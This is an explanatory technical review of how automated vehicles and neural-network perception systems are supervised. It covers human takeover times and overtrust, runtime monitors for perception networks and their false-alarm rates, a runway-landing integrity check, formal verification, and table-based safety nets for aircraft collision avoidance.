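The 28 per cent figure is uncertain because there were only 76 drivers, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 39 per cent. No comparison group drove by hand, so the experiments do not show how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation. Other work does suggest that automation makes people slower to respond. In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, with less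 time left before a collision, when the car was driving. Victor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch and others, in which more automation improved routine performance but made people less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong.

### How long people need to take over

Takeover time is the time from an automated car's request for the driver to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. Across 520 average times, one for each group or condition, the overall average was 2.72 seconds. At 70 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 53 metres in that time.

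The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because people take longer when they have more time. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. The table gives average differences between conditions within the same experiments.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Request by sound rather than on a display alone | −1.41 s |
| Request by vibration rather than on a display alone | −1.41 s |
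| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Any request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Phone or other device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| More time available | +1.35 s |

The table's figures for sound, vibration, anticipation, traffic and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies. Alerts clearly help, but the size of the benefit depends on which experiments are counted. A statistical model of all 520 averages gives a smaller effect for sound, which shortens a typical takeover by 19 per cent, from 2.66 to 2.15 seconds. A newer review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, gives a reduction of 64.7 per cent for takeover alerts and 14.8 per cent for head-up displays, which show information in the driver's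 line of sight. It also links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times, the opposite of the table's result.

An average takeover time can leave out the most dangerous cases. If 99 drivers take over in 2.7 seconds and one never responds, the average is 2.7 seconds, because the last driver has no takeover time to record. A fast takeover can also be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

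In 486 of the 520 results, the driver had received a request. These experiments mostly measure how people respond to an alarm, and provide little evidence about whether they would notice an error without one. The simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* concluded that drivers were generally unsuitable as monitors if they had to recognise a malfunction themselves. It recommended that the car warn the driver of a possible malfunction before entering a bend, but a car can do this only if its software detects the problem.

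### Remote operators and several vehicles

A remote supervisor has less information than a driver because they cannot feel the vehicle move and may see its surroundings only through cameras. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues tested whether vibration could make up for some of the missing information. Eighteen students and researchers watched a simulated car or drone on three large screens. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles converged on it. In some trials, participants wore a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, with the screens either on or off.

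Participants rated their awareness of the situation higher when they wore the vest, even without the screens, and did not report a greater workload. They found drones harder to monitor than cars. Hazards could approach a drone from 14 positions, some above or below it, and a car from eight.

The ratings are weak evidence that the vest improves detection. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which scores on the same questionnaire were more closely related to people's confidence than to what they knew. The trials were also too short to test sustained attention. In a real vehicle, the vest could signal only hazards that the sensors and software had detected, so it would not help with a pedestrian the network had missed.

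These participants watched one vehicle at a time, but a company saves more on staff if each person covers several. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators who help automated vehicles at road works, measures performance when several vehicles request help at once. It addresses Hashimoto and others' earlier question of how many vehicles one person can manage. They also asked how many extra operators must be available while that person is busy with one vehicle. Each of the other vehicles could need its own operator.

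Cars may have to wait for help even when the person monitoring them has a low average workload. Suppose one person covers 20 cars, and each car needs a minute of help once an hour. The person is busy for 20 minutes in every hour, but if the requests arrive at random, about one in three comes while the person is dealing with another. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all 20 cars need help at once, the last one waits 19 minutes. Sharing requests among a team shortens ordinary waits, but helps less when a single event affects the whole fleet.

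### Keeping people alert and practised

People detected failures better when reliability varied, so artificial errors might keep monitors alert. However, Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. She suggested instead that they control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, discusses a related proposal called adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine to keep the benefits of automation with less loss of skill and awareness.

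Simulator practice is another option, and the faster second takeovers in the table suggest that even one rehearsal helps. Rehearsal works best for known failures. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. She also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at work.

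### Experiments compared with real duty

Researchers cannot easily reproduce the long wait for a real failure. If a car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and averages 25 miles an hour, its driver will wait about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, for an error. Experimenters have participants for only an hour or two, so they stage a failure after a few minutes or half an hour. Participants also know they are in an experiment and may expect something to happen. For both reasons, people may monitor better in experiments than they would after months without a failure.

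Other features of the experiments may make people look worse. Only five of the 129 takeover studies used a real car, and a driver who faces no real danger in a simulator has less reason to hurry. On the Volvo test track, a safety driver sat in the back seat. Two of the five drivers who hit the rubbish bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some participants commented that hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. Professional monitors have more at stake, and their employers can select and train them, limit their shifts and check their attention. The Volvo experiments excluded test drivers, whose performance would have been most relevant here.

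Some effects may also differ on real roads. Simulator studies have found that people drive worse just after a period of automation, and more so after a longer one. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues write in *Automation Aftereffects* that it is unknown how far this holds in real-world driving. But there is some evidence from real crashes that drivers also disengage outside experiments. Pipkorn and colleagues' paper on driver responses cites three US investigations of crashes with supervised automation, which found that the drivers had kept their hands off the wheel for long periods.

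### The case for keeping a human monitor

Most research on monitoring counts people's failures. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to this tradition, criticises treating variation in human performance as a defect to remove or control. It argues that this variability is indispensable, and that few of the usual remedies for human error would work if people didn't adapt them to circumstances. Bainbridge similarly pointed out that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants rely on operators to fill the gaps.

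People can often recognise a situation that nobody specified. A driver who sees a mattress sliding off a lorry can work out what will happen next, even if no mattress appeared in the network's training data. In the Volvo experiments, 72 per cent of drivers avoided an obstacle that the car could not handle. Wang and colleagues cite research on search and rescue in which teams of people and robots outperformed fully autonomous systems. In that research, the operator's awareness mattered most when conditions exceeded the robots' abilities.

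A human monitor who makes more errors than the network can also be useful, if the errors are different. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 100 and a driver misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one pedestrian in 1,000. But if all the network's misses happen in thick fog, where the driver misses half of the pedestrians, both will miss one in 200. The driver still halves the number of missed pedestrians, but a company that assumed unrelated errors would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

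Overtrust can also link the driver's errors to the car's. A driver who would have braked for a pedestrian when driving by hand may see the same pedestrian and wait for the car to brake. To estimate how much protection a human monitor provides, a company therefore needs to measure how people perform while supervising the particular system, since they may perform much better when driving by hand.

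## Experiments on programs that monitor neural networks

Unlike a human monitor, a program can examine every output without getting bored or coming to trust the network it checks. To replace a human's ability to notice errors, it must distinguish wrong outputs from right ones without access to the correct answers, and its false alarms must be rare enough for the system to keep working. In tests, most runtime monitors catch some errors and miss others. A false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can mean a thousand false alarms for every correct one in operation.

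### What a monitor can observe

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they observe a network's inputs, internal values or outputs.

The simplest input monitors measure properties such as brightness and noise. Ferreira and colleagues judge them good at detecting sensor defects and changes in the weather, but poor at detecting new kinds of objects. Another input monitor uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it from them. Developers usually train the autoencoder on the same images as the main network, so it tends to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor calculates the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, called the reconstruction error, and raises an alarm when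 this exceeds a limit. Since the monitor never examines the main network, its alarm doesn't depend on whether that network reads the image correctly.

Activation monitors use the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another, which reflect how the network has interpreted the image. Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on which layer a developer should monitor. *TRIM* (2026) cites evidence that early layers are more informative than late ones in detectors that locate objects with laser scans.

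The simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the network's confidence score is low. Networks can be overconfident, as described earlier, and an object detector that completely overlooks a pedestrian may produce no detection and therefore no score to check. Another approach is to train several networks, called an ensemble, from different starting weights and raise an alarm when they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks by running one network several times with random parts switched off.

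Output monitors can also check whether a network's answers stay consistent when the image changes slightly. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) tested this on networks that steer a vehicle along a lane. One version of the monitor mirrors the camera image from left to right and runs the network on both images. If the network steers 10 degrees left on the original, it should steer 10 degrees right on the mirror image. If it steers only 4 degrees right, the uncertainty score is 6. Other versions darken or blur the image, raise its contrast or add noise, none of which should change the steering much. The monitor combines recent scores so that a single odd frame does not cause an alarm.

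The researchers tested this monitor on a small vehicle that followed coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres a second, and on a simulated car. Some tests introduced external problems, such as fog or a covered lane marking, and others introduced internal ones by using badly trained networks. At best, the monitor caught 65 per cent of the external problems and all the internal ones on the small vehicle, and 54 per cent of the external and 88 per cent of the internal ones in simulation. It did as well as or better than methods based on reconstruction error, ensembles and dropout. However, it can miss errors that a network makes consistently. If the network mistakes the edge of a shadow for the edge of the lane in both the original and the mirror image, the steering angles match and the monitor raises no alarm.

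One AI model can also check another's plans, but in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) such checks raised false alarms on 18 to 44 of 91 safe driving plans, depending on the set-up.

### An activation monitor, step by step

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor that is simple enough to follow in full. Many networks contain layers that replace every negative number with zero. Each unit in such a layer, called a neuron, is then either on (above zero) or off (zero), so the whole layer produces a row of ones and zeros. The monitor works as follows:

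1. After training, the developer runs all the training images through the network again and keeps those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each category, the monitor stores the on/off patterns that these images produce in one late layer.
3. The developer chooses a permitted distance γ. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ, so 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2.
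4. In operation, the monitor compares each new pattern with those stored for the category that the network has just output. It raises an alarm if every stored pattern is more than γ away.

For example, if the network classifies a scooter as a car, but the pattern is far from every stored car pattern, the alarm sounds.

The developer chooses γ by trying several values on labelled images. Cheng and colleagues did this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. The table converts their percentages into counts per 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 119.

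| Permitted distance γ | Alarms | Alarms over real errors | Share of the 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Raising γ from 0 to 2 increases the share of alarms that flag real errors from 11 to 32 per cent, but the monitor then misses 100 of the 119 errors. A developer who looked only at the alarms would think the monitor had improved.

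In a second test, on stop signs, 54.5 per cent of the alarms were real at the best setting. The published percentages fit a sample of 240 images with 11 alarms, 6 of them real. With so few alarms, the true share could plausibly be between about 23 and 83 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues point out that every alarm proves that no stored pattern lies within the permitted distance, which they consider an advantage for certification. But this shows only that the pattern is new, not that the output is wrong. At γ = 0, nine out of ten alarms in the digit test occurred when the output was correct.

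### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives exact definitions that separate unfamiliar inputs from errors. It defines a network's scope as the set of inputs for which its output f(x) is correct. An ideal monitor would flag every input outside the scope and no others, whereas an ideal out-of-distribution detector would flag every input that does not come from the same source as the training data.

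It is often unclear how much an input must change before it counts as unfamiliar to a network. Guérin and colleagues took a network that classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly and brightened the photographs in three steps. Accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 per cent. A detector that rejected every photograph brightened by one step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

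The researchers then asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which images they had added to the familiar ones. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and used two networks, which gave 54 cases. Some of the unfamiliar images showed new categories of object. Others were familiar images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, or altered specifically to fool the network.

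When the unfamiliar images showed new categories, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most cases, all of them on familiar images. With altered images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

The 7 per cent figure depends on how many unfamiliar images a test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 6 per cent of 10,000 familiar images and also receives 10,000 images of new categories, which it cannot classify correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94 per cent. If the network receives only 100 images of new categories, the detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14 per cent. A system that rarely encounters new kinds of object may therefore gain much less from such a detector than a balanced test suggests.

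Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or to find unfamiliar images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which records the range of activation values seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites later studies with similar results, where methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at finding failures.

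An alarm can still be justified when the network handles an unfamiliar input correctly, because the developer has no test results for inputs of that kind and the correct output may be luck. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate monitors for three problems: operating conditions outside the design domain, inputs unlike the training data, and suspicious behaviour by the network. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, because a system in use receives both.

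### What the detectors measure

Many detectors may not even be good at finding unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on a network's internal values measure whether those values are unusual, while detectors based on confidence measure whether the network is unsure which of its known categories to choose. Neither type directly measures whether the input comes from a new source.

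In one demonstration, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its internal values for the two overlapped heavily. A standard detector based on these values had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

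Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with the alarm limit set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images passed too. Yet familiar photographs with several objects often produced low confidence because more than one label fitted them.

They also examined the usual remedies:

- Ensembles become less useful as the training data grow, because their members come to agree even though unfamiliar objects still exist.
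- Training a network to be unsure about selected outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but cost more than 10 per cent in accuracy on altered images of familiar objects.
- An extra category for "anything else" worked only when the new objects resembled the examples used to train it. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
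- Larger networks helped, but slowly. Even a detector trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect score with the largest network.

Some poor results come from flaws in the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a category the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who used different benchmarks without this flaw.

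A confidence-based monitor might still be useful for safety, since a network that gives two labels similar scores is more likely to choose the wrong one. It is reasonable for the monitor to raise an alarm over an ambiguous but familiar image, even though this counts as a mistake when the monitor is tested on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The evidence is mixed, since Ferreira and colleagues report that methods based on confidence scores did well at finding unfamiliar and altered inputs but seemed to do worse at finding actual errors. A developer has to measure how many errors such a monitor catches for their own network.

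### False alarms when errors are rare

A monitor that does well in these experiments can still be unusable if errors are very rare. Suppose 1 output in 100,000 is wrong, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of errors and raises false alarms over 1 per cent of correct outputs. In a million outputs, it would catch 9.5 of the 10 errors on average and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real.

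At ten outputs a second, a false alarm would sound every ten seconds on average. A car that braked each time could not drive normally, and a person who received the alarms would soon ignore them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, the same as the error rate.

The share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on how often the network is wrong. At γ = 2, the digit monitor in the table above raised false alarms on about 0.4 per cent of correct outputs, and 32 per cent of its alarms were real. If it checked a network that was wrong once in 100,000 outputs, a million outputs would produce about 4,150 false alarms and fewer than two real ones.

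Tests are often too small to demonstrate the low false-alarm rate that a developer needs. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a monitor that raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios. As the paper notes, this gives 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is no more than 3.6 per cent. A fleet making 10,000 such drives a day could therefore have up to 360 false alarms a day.

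A false alarm that makes a car brake suddenly on a motorway could cause a crash, but one that only marks a recording for later review does little harm. Designers can therefore use a more sensitive threshold for saving recordings than for braking.

### Tracking over time and combining monitors

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting until several outputs in a row look suspicious before it raises an alarm. If each correct output had a 1 per cent chance of looking suspicious, independent of the others, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. Successive camera frames are very similar, however, so whatever made one correct output look suspicious is often still there in the next frame. If each such output has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, the chance of three in a row starting at a given frame is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25 per cent. Waiting also delays the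 response to real errors.

Tracking also gives the monitor information that a single image lacks. In one test in *Taming Silent Failures*, glare made a network miss a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor had tracked this pedestrian at close range and raised an alarm when they disappeared from the network's output without leaving the area. Tracking would not have worked for a pedestrian the network had never detected.

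Combining monitors can reduce either misses or false alarms. Suppose two monitors each catch 80 per cent of errors, raise false alarms on 1 per cent of correct outputs, and make mistakes independently of each other. If either one can trigger an alarm, together they catch 96 per cent of errors, but the false-alarm rate nearly doubles. If both must agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 per cent, but they catch only 64 per cent of errors. If the monitors always miss the same errors, together they catch only 80 per cent, the same as one monitor alone.

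### Shared blind spots

Monitors often miss the same errors because developers build them from the same data as the network. Suppose the people who labelled the training images overlooked pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars. The network learns to ignore such pedestrians, which counts as correct under those labels. An activation monitor raises no alarm because it has stored the resulting patterns as normal. An autoencoder raises none because it was trained on many similar images and reconstructs them well. Ten networks trained on the same labels all classify the road as clear, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error either.

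A monitor that relies on a network's internal values also cannot use a distinction that the network never learned. For this reason, Li and colleagues' detector could hardly separate dogs from cats. Using a separate network as the monitor does not completely solve the problem. Ferreira and colleagues warn that an autoencoder may generalise differently from the network it monitors, even when both have the same training data. The autoencoder may then raise alarms over images that the main network handles well and accept others that the main network gets wrong.

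Developers can look for a monitor's blind spots and train it on them. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) does this with a monitor that predicts collisions for the Apollo driving software in a simulator. The method finds situations that the monitor misjudges, generates similar ones and retrains it. On dangerous situations that the monitor had missed, this beat other ways of choosing new examples by up to 13.2 points on a score that combines misses and false alarms. The monitor gave a median warning of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the monitor checked ten frames a second, that rate would mean 1,800 false alarms in an hour of safe driving. The method works only on blind spots that the simulator can reproduce.

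A check is more independent when it uses information from outside the training data, such as a map, another type of sensor or a physical law.

### A monitor for automatic landing

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses the known dimensions of a runway to check a network that helps an aircraft land. The network finds the runway's four corners in a camera image. A program uses their known locations on the ground to calculate the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation).

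For each corner, the network outputs a position and a standard deviation, which indicates how large its error is likely to be. The training penalises the network both for errors that are large compared with its stated uncertainty and for stating more uncertainty than it needs. The monitor then makes the following check:

1. It finds the pose that best fits the four predicted corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
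2. It calculates where the corners should appear in the image if the aircraft really has that pose.
3. It divides each difference between the predicted and calculated positions by the stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
4. It raises an alarm if the total is too large.

The four corners provide eight numbers, a horizontal and a vertical position for each. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves two degrees of freedom for checking. If the network's errors are normally distributed with the stated standard deviations, the total exceeds a limit t by chance with probability exp(−t/2). A limit of 9.2 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Aircraft use the same method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to detect faulty satellite-navigation signals.

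#### Results

Valentin and colleagues trained several networks on 10,093 runway images and tested them on another 1,261. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for a more conventional design. All the networks could process 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop.

The researchers tested the monitor with one of these networks. On normal images, the totals closely matched the theoretical distribution. They then moved the predicted far end of the runway by 184 metres to imitate a mistake that a network had made. No possible pose fits a runway of the wrong length, so the totals became much larger and clearly separate from the normal ones. The monitor could detect the error without knowing the true position of the corners or the aircraft.

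The network was slightly overconfident, so the researchers suggest increasing its stated standard deviations by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. If every true standard deviation is 20 per cent larger than stated, a limit meant to give 1 per cent false alarms gives about 4 per cent. The effect is greater at stricter limits. A limit of 27.6 should give one false alarm in a million images, or about one every nine hours at 30 images a second. With the same overconfidence, it would give one about every eight minutes.

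#### Errors that still fit the runway

The check cannot detect errors that are consistent with a different pose. If the network shifts all four corners to match a runway seen from slightly further left, the program calculates a pose that is too far left, and the differences remain small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor gets worse as errors at different corners become more correlated, and that it can miss a fault completely if they are perfectly correlated. Bad light or a dirty lens might affect all four corners at once.

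Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in a follow-up study, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*. They explain that the faults hardest to detect also distort the estimated pose most. They therefore calculate a protection level, an upper limit on the pose error that holds with a stated probability even if there is an undetected fault. Suppose an aircraft may be at most 10 metres off to the side. The crew or autopilot can use the estimate if the protection level is 6 metres, but if it is 15 metres, the system marks itself as unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

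This limit depends on assumptions about the faults. If any combination of corner errors is possible, the protection level is infinite, because some combinations cannot be detected. The method therefore considers specific faults, such as an error at one corner, and assigns each a probability. As with the estimates of accuracy without labels, the developer needs information from a source other than the network's outputs.

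### From benchmarks to operation

The landing experiment used one large, artificial fault, so it does not show how many of the network's own errors the monitor would catch. The researchers also cropped each image around the runway in advance, which another program would have to do in an aircraft. They state that further studies must test the system on real-world images. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents an updated collection of runway images, notes that research on vision-based landing typically relies on private data or a single simulator.

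Most other monitors have had even less realistic tests. Eight of the 16 methods that Schotschneider and colleagues list were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images of handwritten digits or everyday objects. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors for an automated vehicle, one that compares different perception networks and one that looks for unfamiliar scenes. The initial evaluation was qualitative and tested each monitor separately, and quantitative trials on public roads are still to come. Several methods also performed poorly in a benchmark study cited by Ferreira and colleagues, although the original papers had reported good results.

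Alarm limits may also stop working when conditions change. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka assume that the data in operation resemble the labelled data they used to choose γ. After a distribution shift, when the developer most needs the monitor, the share of alarms that are real may be quite different.

Developers can measure false alarms in operation fairly easily by running the monitor in real vehicles, without letting it control anything, and counting how often it raises alarms. If errors are very rare but the monitor still raises alarms often, nearly all of those alarms are false, so the count gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate even without labels.

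Errors that a monitor misses are much harder to count, because someone has to label the outputs as right or wrong. If 1 output in 100,000 is wrong, reviewers would have to check about ten million randomly chosen outputs to find 100 errors. Researchers therefore create faults artificially, but a monitor that catches these faults may still miss the errors that a network makes in use.

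## Proofs, and safety layers that do not depend on the network

A developer who could prove that a network never makes a certain error would not need to count how often a monitor misses that error. Researchers have proved such statements, but only for sets of inputs they could define exactly, which nobody can do for most of what a camera records. Engineers can instead accept that the network will make errors and add a simpler component that intervenes before an error does harm.

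### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets an exact condition. For a network f, the condition is usually that the output f(x) lies in a set Y for every input x in a set X. A proof covers every input in X, which testing cannot do unless it tries them all. Verification software searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y, and completes the proof by showing that none exists.

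Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its output is a + b, and the developer wants to prove that this never exceeds 1. A quick method finds the range of each neuron separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so this method only proves that the output is at most 2. A slower method checks each case. If x is zero or positive, b is zero and the output is x. If x is negative, a is zero and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

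The slower method becomes harder as networks grow because each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method has a worst-case running time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Many practical cases are easier than the worst case. The Reluplex software splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, and in the experiments it could ignore many neurons.

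Katz and colleagues tested the software on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. The output is either "clear of conflict" or an instruction to turn. The researchers proved, for example, that a network always gives "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never gives it when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

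These proofs hold for every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated ranges, but they do not show that the aircraft's sensors measure those quantities correctly. The second property also does not specify which way the aircraft should turn, so a network could satisfy it and still turn the wrong way. Engineers have to state and prove each further requirement separately.

### The size of network that software can verify

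*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact solvers such as Reluplex at a few thousand neurons. Newer tools handle larger networks by starting with the quick method, tightening the ranges it gives, and splitting neurons into cases only where the ranges remain too wide. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 13 tools attempted problems of very different sizes.

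| Task of the network | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying larger photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The table shows what the tools attempted, but not what they proved. There is evidence that proofs can succeed at the scale of the third row, because photographs for which a basic method already finds a proof were removed from that set of problems. Proofs are therefore possible for some networks with a few million parameters, but each one covers only tiny changes to a single photograph.

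The difficulty of a proof depends as much on what is being proved as on the size of the network. The 18 problems for VGGNet16 range from changing one pixel of a photograph to changing all of them, with an average of 20 minutes allowed for each. Proving that changing one pixel does not alter the answer is much easier than proving that no small change to the whole image does. Either proof applies only to the photograph tested.

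A completed proof can still be wrong if the software that produced it has errors. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Most tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that when a supposed counterexample lies very close to the limit, the verdict can depend on how a particular program rounds.

### Why "every image of a child" is not a usable set

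To prove that a network always recognises children, a developer would have to define X as the set of all images that show a child. But the network receives only pixel values, and nobody can write an exact condition for which combinations of them show a person.

Developers therefore use sets they can write down, such as all images in which every pixel is within a small distance of its value in one photograph. In the competition's traffic-sign problems, researchers chose three photographs for each of three networks and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, which gave 45 problems based on nine photographs.

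Enlarging the set does not produce the one the developer wants. Suppose a photograph shows a child in a dark coat in front of a pale wall. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the coat is 40 and the wall is 200. If the child moves slightly to one side, some pixels along the outline change from 40 to 200, so a set that includes the new image must allow changes of 160. But such a set also allows every pixel of the coat to match the wall, so it includes a picture of an empty wall, for which "child" is the wrong answer.

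Another approach is to describe images using a second network that generates them. In one set of competition problems, the generator produces a camera image of a vehicle from its distance and four other numbers. A tool can then try to prove that the network being checked estimates the distance nearly correctly for every image generated from a given range of those five numbers. The proof would cover only the generator's images, so someone would still have to show that real roads produce no others.

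Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements concern objects and their positions rather than pixels. They propose that perception software produce an explicit description of the scene, which conventional software can check against rules. This makes the rules easier to write, but if the network leaves a child out of the description, checking the description alone will not find the error.

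### Estimates in place of proofs

Levy and Perl recommend statistical estimates for networks too large to verify exactly. Their method, RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input and, after each change, records the highest score the network gives any wrong category. It then fits a bell curve to these scores, rescaling them if necessary, and calculates the chance that a random change would push a wrong category above a chosen limit. On small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's results differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1 per cent. It took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

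An extended version averages such results over a random sample of inputs from one category and calculates a margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality. At 95 per cent confidence, the inequality requires about 15,000 inputs for an upper limit within 0.01 of the sample average, and about 15 billion for one within 0.00001. The sample must also represent the conditions of use, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always fit a bell curve. The method is useful for comparing networks or finding fragile categories, but demonstrating very low error rates remains difficult.

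### Correcting a network with a table

Engineers working on collision avoidance calculate a large table of advisories in advance. The table gives them a correct answer for every situation on a fixed list, which developers of camera networks don't have. It needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, but a recent flight computer has about half a gibibyte, so researchers have trained networks to reproduce the table in less space.

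Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built a system that corrects every mistake such a network makes on the table:

1. Train the network to reproduce the table.
2. Run it on every entry and compare its output with the correct advisory.
3. Store each entry that it gets wrong in a smaller table of exceptions.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest entry and look it up among the exceptions. Use the network only if the entry is not there.

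The network is deliberately trained and tested on the same data, because the list of possible inputs is complete and the network only has to compress it. Normally, using the same data for both would be a serious mistake.

The researchers tested simplified open-source versions of two systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. The turning system uses 40 networks for about 2.15 million entries. Its networks got 99.65 per cent right, leaving about 7,500 exceptions, and the whole system took up 4.76 mebibytes. The climbing system uses nine networks for about 36.5 million entries. Its networks got 97.77 per cent right, leaving about 810,000 exceptions, and the whole system took up 223 mebibytes. On an ordinary processor, both produced an advisory in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

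Christensen and colleagues compared networks of many shapes and found that three to five hidden layers with about 50 to 100 neurons each worked best. The shape affects only how much memory the system needs. A worse network needs a longer list of exceptions, but the network and list together still match the table at every entry.

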